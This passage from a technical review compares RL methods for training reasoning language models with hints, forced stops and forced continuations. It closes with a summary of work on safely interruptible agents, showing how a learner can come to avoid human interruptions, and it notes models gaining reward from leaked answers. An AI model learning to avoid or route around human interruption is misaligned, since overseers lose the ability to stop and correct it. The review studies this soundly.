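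Liao and colleagues trained three models on 15,000 mathematics problems and tested them without hints on the six benchmarks used for LUFFY. SAGE averaged 1.2 to 2.0 points more than GRPO. It also beat LUFFY and Scaf-GRPO, a method that takes its hints from a stronger model. For each method, they report the checkpoint that scored best on these same benchmarks, which inflates all the scores somewhat. SAGE took 2.3 times as long to train as GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model. A lighter version, which sets the hint level from the previous pass over the data, took 1.2 times as long as GRPO. It kept about half to two-thirds of SAGE's gain on two of the models, but only 0.2 points on the third.

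As Llama-3.2-3B trained with SAGE, fewer problems needed a hint. SAGE always tries each problem without a hint first, so this means more groups of rollouts contained a success without one. However, the run went over the problems about four times, so some of the improvement may come from memorizing particular answers.

Liao and colleagues also directly compared keeping the hint in the update's prompt with removing it, using Qwen3-4B and 4,500 very hard problems. Both versions generated answers with hints. When tested without hints, the model averaged 59.2 if the update had kept the hint and 56.5 if it had removed it. They describe no importance ratio for the version that removed the hint, so the result is evidence against removing it without correction, but little evidence about removing it with correction.

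### What the correction does

Suppose a hint raises the probability that a solution opens with "Factor" from 0.03 to 0.6. With or without the hint, half of the solutions that open with "Factor" are correct, and a tenth of the others are correct. The expected return without the hint is 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.1 = 0.112, and its exact gradient with respect to the logit for "Factor" is 0.03 × (0.5 − 0.112) = 0.0116.

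If the trainer samples with the hint but updates on the original prompt without an importance ratio, the gradient is 0.096, about eight times too large. This calculation uses the mean hinted reward, 0.34, as the baseline. The importance ratio is 0.03/0.6 = 0.05 for "Factor" and 0.97/0.4, or about 2.4, for the other openings together. Multiplying each term by its ratio brings the gradient back to 0.0116.

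The error can grow during training. In ordinary on-policy learning, a token that the policy learns to avoid soon stops appearing, so updates gradually stop lowering its probability. With a hint, the sampler may keep drawing the token, so an uncorrected update keeps pushing its probability on the original prompt towards zero. This may explain why the gradients spiked, the gap between the two sets of log-probabilities widened, and the reward collapsed when Agrawal and colleagues trained on the original prompt without a ratio.

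As with replayed rollouts, the exact correction multiplies the token ratios across the whole answer. If two tokens each have a ratio of 0.05 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the answer's ratio is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so the policy would write it 400 times less often without the hint. Agrawal and colleagues prove that weighting whole answers this way gives an unbiased estimate of the unhinted gradient.

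They also calculate how the correction redistributes credit. Let $p$ be the success rate without the hint and $q$ the rate with it. Across hinted answers, the average ratio is

$$\frac{p}{q}\ \text{for successes},\qquad \frac{1-p}{1-q}\ \text{for failures}$$

With $p=0.01$ and $q=0.5$, successes receive 2% of their usual credit on average, and failures receive almost twice their usual penalty. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that failures on hard problems still produce an update even when $p$ is close to zero.

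That update is very small, though. Write $S$ for the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own unhinted successes, and $F$ for the same average over its unhinted failures. Since $pS+(1-p)F=0$, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias, the two parts of the corrected update add up to

$$p(1-q)\,S-(1-p)\,q\,F=p\,S$$

With an exact correction, the average update is the ordinary gradient of the unhinted return, which shrinks in proportion to $p$, the success rate without the hint. The correction therefore can't make the average update on a hard problem larger than it would be in unhinted training. A hint can make the estimate less noisy, but only if the weights are fairly even. For example, a hundred attempts might produce about fifty successes with an average weight of 0.02, instead of one success with a weight of 1.

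### One ratio per token

In their actual training, Agrawal and colleagues give each token its own ratio:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,h,y_{<t})}$$

With this per-token ratio, the two tokens that depend on the hint in a correct 200-token answer each have a weight of 0.05, and the other 198 each have a weight of 1. The exact correction would give every token a weight of 0.0025. The update mainly reinforces the steps after the key idea, much as training from a masked prefix does, but the model learns them in the context of the original prompt. Like ExGRPO's ratio, this one doesn't account for how rarely the policy would get that far without the hint. This biases the update, but it also makes the update sizeable on a hard problem.

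Agrawal and colleagues also bound the variance of the ratio. If adding any one of the hint's $n$ tokens changes the log-probability of an answer token by at most $\eta$, the part of the ratio due to the hint lies between $e^{-n\eta}$ and $e^{n\eta}$. They infer that trainers should use the shortest hint that restores a signal. The bound doesn't depend on the answer's length because it covers one answer token at a time. Over an answer of $T$ tokens, the product of these per-token factors can reach $e^{Tn\eta}$. The proof of unbiasedness covers the whole-answer ratio and the variance bound covers the per-token ratio, so neither ratio has both guarantees.

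Clipping adds a second bias. In ordinary GRPO all ratios start at 1, but here they differ from 1 before the first update, so clipping takes effect immediately. By the formula, with limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a token with a ratio of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.05 in a success and none in a failure. A token with probability 0.3 given the hint and 0.6 without it has a ratio of 2, so it gets no credit in a success and twice the usual penalty in a failure. The hinted groups can therefore only lower the probability of tokens with a ratio above 1.2. Agrawal and colleagues also train on every problem without its hint, which can offset this bias on problems that produce a training signal without the hint.

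### Training on the original prompt in other ways

*Think Outside the Policy* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces In-Context Steered Policy Optimization (ICPO), which uses a solved example of a different problem as the hint, so the hint cannot contain the answer. Each group consists of seven ordinary attempts and one that the model writes after reading the example. ICPO keeps the hinted attempt only if it is correct. As in Off-Context GRPO, the ratio is a token's probability given the original prompt divided by its probability when the example is included.

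ICPO then passes this ratio $\rho$ through a function like the one in LUFFY, $f(\rho)=\rho/(\rho+0.01)$. By the chain rule, a token's weight is $0.01\rho/(\rho+0.01)^2$, which is 0.14 for a ratio of 0.05 and about 0.01 for a ratio of 1. ICPO therefore gives most weight to tokens that the help made much more likely, whereas Off-Context GRPO gives most weight to tokens that the help didn't affect. This makes ICPO's update closer to imitation of the helped answer. Failed answers with help never enter the group, so the loss doesn't penalize them.

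*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO; Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) trains on unhinted attempts in the usual way and also has the model attempt problems with part of the reference solution and feedback in the prompt. It accepts a guided answer only if that answer earns a higher reward than every unguided attempt. With rewards of 0 and 1, this requires the guided answer to be correct and all the unguided attempts to fail. A supervised loss, which uses no ratio, then trains the model to produce the accepted answer from the original prompt. The guided prompt asks for a standalone solution, which makes sense because the model would otherwise learn to refer to a hint that isn't there.

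The table shows how strongly each treatment weights the tokens of a correct answer, relative to that treatment's own advantage or loss. The weights can be meaningfully compared only within a row, because the methods also scale their updates differently.

| Treatment on the original prompt | Token with ratio 0.05 | Token with ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, with two tokens at 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
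| Off-Context GRPO | 0.05 | 1 |
| ICPO | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| RGPO | 1 | 1 |

Giving hinted answers full weight lets RGPO quickly raise the probability of a very unlikely answer. In a simplified model with two possible responses, and hints that succeed at some fixed minimum rate, Phan and colleagues prove that the time to reach a given success rate grows with $\log(1/p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the initial rate. Plain GRPO needs time at least proportional to $1/p_0$, most of it spent waiting for a first success. However, RGPO no longer follows the gradient of the unhinted return, because an answer that the model copied from the hint counts as much as one that it nearly found alone.

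The acceptance rule made a large difference in the simulation. Each hard problem required four difficult decisions, and the reference solutions were wrong about three of the eight types of decision. Plain GRPO solved none of the hard test problems, while RGPO solved 99.5% after accepting an average of only 7.4 guided answers per run. Training directly on the faulty references reached 12.8%, and RGPO without its acceptance rule did about the same. The same difficult decisions recurred across problems, so a few examples helped more than they probably would in real mathematics.

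Phan and colleagues give the most direct evidence that training reward can rise without improving performance when hints are removed. When the simulated policy always saw the full solution, including the answer, its unhinted accuracy fell to the chance level of 1%. A real model trained with full hints quickly earned high rewards, at first by giving the answer in a few tokens, but scored poorly on validation problems without hints. These runs differ from RGPO in how much the hint reveals, how often it appears, and which prompt the update uses. They show the danger of giving away the answer, but a hint that gives a plan, like those in SAGE, may be much safer.

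### Hint reliance

Xia and colleagues keep the hint in the update and try to choose hints that the model will depend on less. Their method, HiLL, trains a second model to write them. They define the hint reliance of an answer as

$$d(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,h)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Before the update, an answer's reliance on the hint is minus the logarithm of its exact importance ratio. The answer with a ratio of 0.0025 has a reliance of $\log 400$, or about 6.0. An answer equally likely with and without the hint has a reliance of zero.

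Averaging over the correct hinted answers gives $\bar d$, and Xia and colleagues prove that

$$\bar d=\log\frac{q}{p}+\mathrm{KL},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\ge q\,e^{-\bar d}$$

The KL term measures how much the distribution of correct answers differs with and without the hint. Because this term is never negative, if half the hinted answers succeed and the average reliance is 6.0, the model must already solve the problem without the hint at least 0.12% of the time.

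Xia and colleagues call this a transfer bound, but it describes the current policy and doesn't predict what the policy will learn from an update. It also implies that a useful hint must have nonzero reliance. For example, a hint that raises the success rate from 1% to 50% has an average reliance of at least $\log 50$, or about 3.9.

For each problem on which all attempts fail, the hint writer reads the problem, one failed attempt and the reference solution, and writes four hints. The solver then makes eight attempts with each valid hint. The hint's reward is

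$$\left(1-\hat q^{\,8}-(1-\hat q)^8\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(\hat d,0)}{0.3}\right)$$

where $\hat q$ is the measured success rate and $\hat d$ is the average reliance per token. The first factor is the chance of a group with both successes and failures, and the second favours low reliance. A hint that reveals the answer or a key computation, or breaks the required format, gets −0.2. GRPO trains the hint writer on the four rewards, and the solver trains on the attempts made with the best hint.

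Dividing by length makes the penalty usable but weakens its link to the bound. A total reliance of 6.0 spread over 500 tokens is 0.012 per token, which reduces the hint's reward by 4%. In a 50-token answer, the same two hint-dependent tokens would reduce it by a third. The formula therefore gives a higher reward to hints that lead to long answers, even when the key step depends just as much on the hint.

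Xia and colleagues compared HiLL with a version that leaves out the second factor. Both versions greatly reduced the number of all-fail groups, but without the factor the solver relied more and more on hints during training. When tested without hints on the six benchmarks, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 24.6 with the full method and 23.7 without the factor, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44.2 and 42.7. This suggests that some of the signal restored by high-reliance hints doesn't carry over to prompts without hints. The evidence is indirect, and the version without the factor still scored above GRPO, so its hints were of some use. HiLL took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long per step as GRPO.

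The penalty changed the hints. For a geometry problem about a moving line segment, HiLL's hint was to introduce a parameter and then eliminate it, while the hint from the version without the penalty set up the coordinates and equations. But HiLL's hints can still leak the answer. One published example asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The answer is 25, and the hint mentions a result "just above 25". The per-token measure may easily miss such a leak, because the final answer takes up only a few tokens.

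### Comparisons that isolate the prompt

Every method beats GRPO on tests without hints.

| Method | Prompt in the hinted update | Model | Mathematics tests | GRPO | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | With hint | Llama-3.2-3B | Six | 21.9 | 23.9 |
| SAGE | With hint | Qwen2.5-7B | Six | 41.1 | 42.3 |
| SAGE | With hint | Qwen3-4B | Six | 68.7 | 70.0 |
| HiLL | With hint | Llama-3.2-3B | Six | 21.9 | 24.6 |
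| HiLL | With hint | Qwen2.5-7B | Six | 41.1 | 44.2 |
| Off-Context GRPO | Original | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Three | 17.6 | 19.4 |
| Off-Context GRPO | Original | Qwen2.5-3B | Three | 23.5 | 25.2 |
| Off-Context GRPO | Original | Qwen2.5-7B | Three | 27.8 | 31.7 |
| ICPO | Original | Qwen3-1.7B | Six | 48.4 | 52.5 |
| ICPO | Original | Qwen3-8B | Six | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| ICPO | Original | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six | 43.4 | 53.2 |
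| RGPO | Original | Qwen2.5-3B | Four | 19.7 | 26.8 |

The larger gains in the lower rows can't be attributed to the original prompt, since the hints, training problems and losses all differ. Some of ICPO's gain may also come from extra sampling. When Huang and colleagues gave GRPO sixteen attempts per problem instead of eight, its average on the smallest model rose to 50.7, a gain more than half as large as ICPO's. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ICPO scores 53.2, below the corrected 57.0 that Limozin and colleagues report for supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. RGPO beat the strongest rival in its comparison, a hint method called HINT, by 5.0 points. It also improved models that solve problems from images, but none of these experiments varies only the prompt.

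Besides the SAGE ablation, the closest test is Agrawal and colleagues' comparison of Off-Context GRPO with their own rerun of POPE. They selected MATH problems that the model failed in all 64 attempts, which gave 595 problems for the 7-billion-parameter model. Both methods used these problems with and without the same partial solutions in the prompt. POPE kept the partial solution in the update, while Off-Context GRPO removed it and applied the per-token ratio. The scores are averages over AIME problems from 1983 to 2026, Gaokao2023 and OmniMath. The training column gives unaided success on the selected MATH problems.

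| Model | Tests, hint kept | Tests, hint removed | Training problems, hint kept | Training problems, hint removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 17.9 | 19.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 3B | 24.0 | 25.2 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| 7B | 30.3 | 31.7 | 6.8 | 6.2 |

Removing the hint from the prompt in the update scored 1.2 to 1.5 points higher on new problems than keeping it, at every model size. The largest model's scores are averages over three runs, but most of its gap comes from Gaokao2023, where scores varied by about two points between runs. The smaller models had one run each. Keeping the hint did better on the hard training problems, by a wide margin at 3 billion parameters, possibly because the correction reduces the credit for steps the model could hardly have found alone.

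Agrawal and colleagues conclude that smaller models have more trouble carrying over what they learn from hinted prompts. Their reruns of PrefixRL and BREAD scored below plain GRPO at both smaller sizes, though by only 0.1 points in two of the four cases. POPE, however, scored slightly above GRPO at both sizes. The kind of help also matters. On the 7-billion-parameter model, they replaced partial solutions with written hints. Off-Context GRPO then scored slightly below GRPO over five benchmarks when the hints were fixed, and about 1.4 points above it when the hints were adapted during training.

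Part of POPE's deficit may also come from an instruction in the prompts. Agrawal and colleagues tell the model not to repeat, copy or paraphrase the partial solution. In *POPE*'s own experiments, a similar instruction made the model better with guidance and worse without it. The shared training data suggests that the rerun used these prompts, but a rerun that lets the model restate the partial solution would show how much of the gap remains.

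## What does a model learn when its thinking is cut off or prolonged?

Trainers usually remove hints and prefixes before people use the model, but a limit on thinking often stays because whoever runs the model pays for every token. Under such a limit, a policy can learn to reach its answer sooner or to answer well from unfinished reasoning. It may also learn to keep its reasoning short even when the limit allows much more, which lowers its accuracy on hard problems.

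### Forcing at test time

Muennighoff and colleagues used budget forcing only at test time, when the weights no longer change, so their results show how a model responds to a forced stop or a forced "Wait", but not what it would learn from training with them. The same is true of the budget control in NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano models. *Star Elastic* (2026) extends that control by letting a smaller model think and a larger one answer.

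Forcing a model to stop thinking can be very useful at test time. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B about 4,100 tokens for each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model ran out of tokens on 96% of the questions and scored 4.0%, mostly because its answers were missing rather than wrong. When a program closed the thinking and added a cue for the answer, the score rose to 60.3% without any training.

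Forced continuation is less dependable. Repeatedly adding "Wait" raised the score of Muennighoff and colleagues' model on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%. But *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most or all of the model's scaling curve to the cuts, which lower accuracy at small budgets. A fourth "Wait" raised the model's score and a fifth lowered it. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) combines the two edits to get an exact length. The program adds "Wait" until thinking reaches a set number of tokens, then lets it end.

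### Three ways to train with a forced stop

*Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the policy 1,000 tokens for thinking and another 1,000 for the solution. If the policy is still thinking when it reaches the first limit, the program appends the end-of-thinking token and the policy writes a solution from its thinking so far. GRPO then applies one reward to the whole response. The derivation for insertions implies that the loss should exclude the appended token, but the paper's gradient formula does not exclude it.

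*Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AnytimeReasoner, which lets the policy think for up to 8,000 tokens and makes copies of the thinking that end at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. The program adds an ellipsis, the end-of-thinking token and the words "Final Answer" to each copy. The policy then writes four short answers for each copy, and their average score is the reward for that cut. The loss excludes the added tokens.

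A thinking token gets credit only for cuts that come after it. If $P_j$ is the weight the trainer gives to cut $j$ and $r_j$ is the score there, a token before cut $j$ and after the previous one has the return $R_j=\sum_{k\ge j}P_k r_k$. Budget relative policy optimization, or BRPO, subtracts the baseline

$$V_j=\frac{j-1}{m}V_1+\frac{m-j+1}{m}V_2$$

where $m$ is the number of cuts. $V_1$ is a weighted average of this attempt's own scores at earlier cuts, with recent scores counting most, multiplied by the total weight of the cuts still to come. $V_2$ is the group's average return over those remaining cuts. Early in the thinking the baseline relies on the group, and later it relies more on how far this attempt has already got.

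Suppose all four cuts have equal weight, an attempt scores 0, 0, 1 and 1, and its group averages 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If each step back halves a score's weight in $V_1$, the formula gives these values:

| Part of the thinking | Return | Baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.17 | +0.33 |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 0.50 | 0.09 | +0.41 |
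| 6,000 to 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.13 | +0.12 |

The part of the attempt in which the answer becomes correct gets the most credit, whereas GRPO would give every token the same credit. The rule favours reaching the correct answer early, since an attempt that is right at all four cuts gets a return of 1 and one that is right only at the last cut gets 0.25. It doesn't penalize thinking that continues after the answer is settled.

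*S-GRPO* (Dai, Yang and Si, 2025) also cuts copies of a complete rollout, but at eight random points. At each cut, the program inserts "Time is limited, stop thinking and start answering." and the end-of-thinking token, and the policy then answers. The eight cut copies and the complete rollout form the group. The earliest correct answer earns a reward of 1, the next correct one 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on, while wrong answers earn 0.

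In an example rollout, the first four cuts give wrong answers, while the last four cuts and the complete rollout give correct ones. The table compares the advantages under this decaying reward with those under a reward of 1 for every correct answer.

| Answer given after | Equal rewards | Decaying rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts 1 to 4 (wrong) | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Cut 5 | +0.44 | +0.78 |
| Cut 6 | +0.44 | +0.28 |
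| Cut 7 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Cut 8 | +0.44 | −0.09 |
| Complete thinking | +0.44 | −0.15 |

With decaying rewards, the complete rollout has a negative advantage even though its answer is correct. Training therefore discourages the reasoning after the point where the policy could already answer.

Dai and colleagues' loss formula covers every token of each response, and they don't mention masking the inserted sentence. If applied as written, the formula trains the policy to write "Time is limited" itself at points where stopping gave an early correct answer.

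### Reasoning length when nothing cuts it

All three methods shortened reasoning in tests that neither cut off nor prolonged the thinking. Qi and colleagues report clearly shorter thinking and better accuracy than with GRPO, although their reward has no length penalty. The table gives figures for the other two methods.

| Training | Starting model | Test | Tokens, before and after | Accuracy (%), before and after |
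|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic Reasoning | DeepScaleR-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 32% fewer | 41.0, 35.0 |
| Elastic Reasoning | DeepCoder-14B | LiveCodeBench | 17,815, 11,145 | 58.1, 58.4 |
| S-GRPO | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Average of five | 9,147, 3,556 | 70.0, 76.1 |
| S-GRPO | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Average of five | 5,727, 3,253 | 80.4, 81.1 |
| S-GRPO | Qwen3-8B | Average of five | 8,293, 4,922 | 81.9, 84.3 |
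| S-GRPO | Qwen3-14B | Average of five | 7,251, 4,322 | 84.4, 85.8 |

Xu and colleagues also tested which part of the response had improved. They had either the original or the trained model think for 1,000 tokens on AIME 2024 problems, then had either model write the solution. Accuracy was 4.8% when the original model did both, 7.9% when the trained model did only the thinking, 14.2% when it wrote only the solution, and 17.5% when it did both. So the model mostly learned to answer from unfinished reasoning, and to a lesser degree to make its first 1,000 tokens more useful.

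The model did not learn to stop at the training limit of 1,000 tokens. In a separate evaluation, the same starting model wrote about 9,500 tokens per AIME 2024 problem, so a cut of a third would still leave it far above that limit. The reduction is puzzling because the model never had to decide during training whether to stop at any point past 1,000 tokens. Either it learned to reason more directly and this carried over to longer reasoning, or the appended end-of-thinking token, if it was included in the loss, directly made the model more likely to stop. Xu and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

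### Limits without a forced answer

A trainer can also cut responses off at a token limit without inserting any text. *THINKPRUNE* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discards everything past the limit, so a response that hasn't reached an answer by then gets zero reward. The prompt states the limit during training. Lowering the limit in stages from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000 shortened R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's responses from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, averaged over four mathematics tests, while accuracy rose from 56.8% to 57.4%. Responses from the larger QwQ-32B shrank from 8,763 tokens to 4,494, and its accuracy fell by 3.2 points.

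Hou and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens at test time. On AIME 2024, the small model still averaged 5,631 tokens, well above its training limit. They take this as a sign that pruning preserves deep reasoning on hard problems.

Zavidnyi and colleagues found a much larger loss. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO under limits of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, again giving unfinished responses zero reward, and tested it on AIME 2024 and 2025 with up to 64,000 tokens. The untrained model averaged 27,300 tokens, while the models trained at the lower and higher limits averaged 5,000 and 6,200. At their own training limits, the two trained models scored 34.8 and 42.4 points above the untrained one. At 64,000 tokens, they scored 30.2 and 24.6 points below it. The reversal appeared in all eighteen runs, which covered three model families with three random seeds for each condition. The researchers call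 this effect budget internalization.

The damage depends on the task. On LiveCodeBench, training at the higher limit cut the model's average length from 38,300 tokens to 8,300 and lowered its score by only one point, so much of what training removed was evidently of little use.

Earlier stopping doesn't explain the whole loss. Zavidnyi and colleagues took the model trained at 4,096 tokens, removed its answers and appended "Wait" up to four times. The model wrote about 2,600 more tokens per AIME problem, but its accuracy at the largest budget did not change. Training seems to have changed how the model reasons as well as when it stops. The test is limited, though, because the extra tokens are only about a tenth of what the untrained model used.

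#### Zero, mask or forced answer

DAPO and similar recipes can drop an unfinished rollout from the loss, penalize it further or force an answer, instead of scoring it as an ordinary failure. An invented example shows why dropping it may not be enough. Suppose a policy works quickly in 20% of its attempts and gets half of those right. In the other 80% it works thoroughly and would be right 80% of the time, but it always overruns the limit. The gradient on the logit for working quickly is given below, where a positive value means that training favours quick work.

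| Treatment of attempts that overrun | Gradient |
|---|---|
| No limit, so they finish | −0.048 |
| Reward of zero | +0.080 |
| Masked, but counted as zero in the group average | +0.064 |
| Masked and left out of the average | 0 |
| Forced answer, correct 25% of the time | +0.040 |
| Forced answer, correct 50% of the time | 0 |

The limit on thinking length reverses the direction of learning, toward shorter attempts. Masking the long attempts stops training from directly discouraging them, but if their rewards still lower the group average, successful short attempts keep a positive advantage. Forcing an answer at the limit weakens the preference for short attempts in proportion to how often the forced answer is correct.

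Zavidnyi and colleagues compared four treatments at the 8,192-token limit, running each once. The overlength penalty falls from 0 to −1 over the last 512 tokens.

| Training | AIME accuracy at 8,192 tokens | AIME accuracy at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 78.8 |
| Zero reward | 50.4 | 56.5 |
| Masked | 38.3 | 59.7 |
| Overlength penalty | 44.2 | 50.0 |
| Forced answer | 7.0 | 77.2 |

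Masking recovered only three of the 22 points lost with zero reward. Forced answers recovered nearly all of them, but at 8,192 tokens the model trained this way did no better than the untrained one. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this a trade-off. However, they tested every model at that limit without forcing an answer. The model had practised answering when a program interrupted it, but the test cut off responses at the limit and scored them as wrong. The fair measure of what it gained would be its edited return, meaning its score with the forced answer in place, which they don't report.

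The result also seems to conflict with Elastic Reasoning, where training with forced answers did shorten uncut reasoning and lowered the AIME score by six points. The difference may come from where the reasoning is cut. A forced answer to a hard problem after only 1,000 tokens is nearly always wrong, so long attempts still do worse than short ones. After 8,192 tokens the forced answer is correct more often, so training favours short attempts less strongly. Nobody has tested this explanation by moving the cut while keeping the model and training problems the same.

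Other changes had smaller or less helpful effects. GRPO's division by response length gives short correct answers extra weight, but replacing it with division by a constant left accuracy at 55.6% with 64,000 tokens. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model raised accuracy with 64,000 tokens to 70.1% but lowered it by 18 points at the training limit. Training on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, gave 72.0% with 64,000 tokens. Only 24% of responses to GSM8K problems overran the training limit, compared with 79% on the usual training set.

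### Anticipation or a reward for brevity?

Shorter reasoning after training with cuts might mean that the policy predicts a cut and shortens its reasoning to finish first, or only that short attempts earned more reward. The best available evidence, from Dai and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-8B, supports the second explanation. They trained versions with and without cuts, and with and without a reward that favours short or early answers. The table cells give average uncut length, with accuracy in brackets.

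| | No reward for brevity | Reward for brevity |
|---|---|---|
| No cuts in training | 8,150 tokens (82.3%) | 4,914 tokens (82.6%) |
| Cuts in training | 8,179 tokens (83.0%) | 4,922 tokens (84.3%) |

The untrained model averaged 8,293 tokens. Cuts made almost no difference to length, and a reward for brevity reduced it by about 40% with or without them. The lengths were similar even though the two rewards differ, since the version without cuts penalizes correct answers that are longer than average. The bottom left cell also suggests that scoring the inserted "Time is limited" doesn't shorten reasoning by itself.

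But in S-GRPO, the program cuts only copies, so the original rollout runs to its natural end and can still earn full reward. Anticipating such a cut would give a policy no incentive to finish sooner. In Elastic Reasoning, the cut ends the only attempt, so a solution that needs 3,000 tokens of thinking usually fails. The cut therefore rewards shorter thinking, and a policy can adapt to it without representing the cut. Zavidnyi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their measurements whether the model represents the limit they set or has simply shifted towards the lengths that succeeded.

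They also ran a supervised comparison that kept length roughly constant. One model imitated its own correct solutions that had ended naturally within 4,096 tokens. Another imitated solutions that a program had cut off at 4,096 tokens and completed with a forced answer that turned out to be correct. When allowed 64,000 tokens, the first scored 83.0% on AIME and the second 40.4%, compared with 78.8% before training. Training on short solutions therefore didn't harm the model unless they had been cut off.

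That looks like an effect of the cut itself, but two other differences could contribute. First, the cut solutions came from attempts that would have run past 4,096 tokens, presumably on harder problems. Second, supervised training normally computes the loss on the whole response. If it did so here, the model learned to imitate the inserted end-of-thinking token in the middle of unfinished reasoning. Masking that token from the loss would prevent this.

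To test more clearly whether a policy anticipates the cut, a trainer could put a signal in half the prompts, cut the thinking only when the signal is present, and later measure the length of uncut reasoning with and without it. The reasoning should be shorter only with the signal if the policy anticipates the cut, and shorter in both cases if the policy has learned to write less in general.

Zavidnyi and colleagues came close to this when they trained a model with the sentence "You have a 4k-token reasoning budget" at the start of its thinking and cut the thinking off at that length. When tested on AIME without a cutoff, the trained model averaged 2,500 tokens with the sentence and 5,600 without it, while the untrained model averaged 23,400 and 27,300. The trained model thus responded more strongly to the sentence in relative terms, but most of the shortening remained without it. In a further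 test, changing the sentence's position had marginal effects on length and accuracy. Because every training prompt contained the sentence, training never required the model to tell limited problems from unlimited ones, and the result doesn't show whether it could learn to.

### Training with forced continuation

Conversely, forced continuation might teach a policy to stop too soon, because the policy always gets more time when it tries to stop. In the earlier stop and "Wait" calculation, the exact gradient of the edited return increases the probability of trying to stop whenever the forced continuation succeeds more often than average.

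*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* is the nearest published method, but its design largely rules this out. Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano add one new token to the vocabulary, and when the model would stop thinking, a program inserts this token instead. The token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, starts with the values for "Wait". GRPO then updates this embedding and no other weights, rewarding correct answers in the required format. Training forces one continuation per problem, and testing forces up to three.

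The new vector can affect only text that comes after the token, so training can't change the probability of the first attempt to stop, whatever the reward. Leaving the removed stop out of the loss makes no difference here, because its term has no gradient with respect to the vector. Without forcing, the model behaves as it did before training. The vector could still affect when the model stops again after a forced continuation, but during training that second stop takes effect and brings no further help.

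With three forced continuations, the learned token helped most on easier problems:

| Model | Test | No forcing | "Wait" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 78.1 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 23.5 | 22.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 88.8 | 91.7 | 94.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 78.4 | 84.9 | 93.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 35.7 | 38.4 | 41.3 |

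For these scores, a second language model judged the answers that a pattern-matching program couldn't read. With the program alone, the smallest model's gain on GSM8K would be 14.8 points instead of 5.6, because the learned token also led the model to put more of its answers in the required box. A continuation can therefore earn reward by fixing the answer's format as well as by correcting the reasoning.

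None of these studies trains all of a model's weights with a forced "Wait" and then measures whether the model stops thinking too soon when the forcing ends. Such a study would need a control model trained on the same problems with the same reward but without forcing. The most direct measurement would be the probability each model gives to the end-of-thinking token at the same points in the same unfinished solutions. Total length is a less direct measure because it could also change if the reasoning itself became shorter or longer.

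## Does theory predict that a learner will adapt to edits of its actions?

The studies of forced thinking do not settle whether a policy learns to rely on a forced "Wait". *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses the more general question of how people could override a learning robot without changing what it learns.

In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it in, so those trips earn nothing. Trips therefore earn 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owners want it to fetch boxes.

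Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as an event in the world. If $\pi$ is the learner's own policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is a fixed policy that takes over during interruptions, the robot's actual behaviour in state $s$ is

$$\theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s)+(1-\theta I(s))\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here $I(s)$ is the chance that the situation calls for an interruption, and $\theta$ is the chance that the interruption takes effect. A learner is safely interruptible if $\pi$ converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. A safely interruptible robot would keep trying to fetch boxes.

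Whether a learner is safely interruptible can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two classic algorithms, keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, both move the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next. Q-learning computes that value from the best action available in the next state, regardless of which action is taken there. Sarsa uses the action actually taken, which may have been an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update instead uses an action sampled from the learner's own policy.

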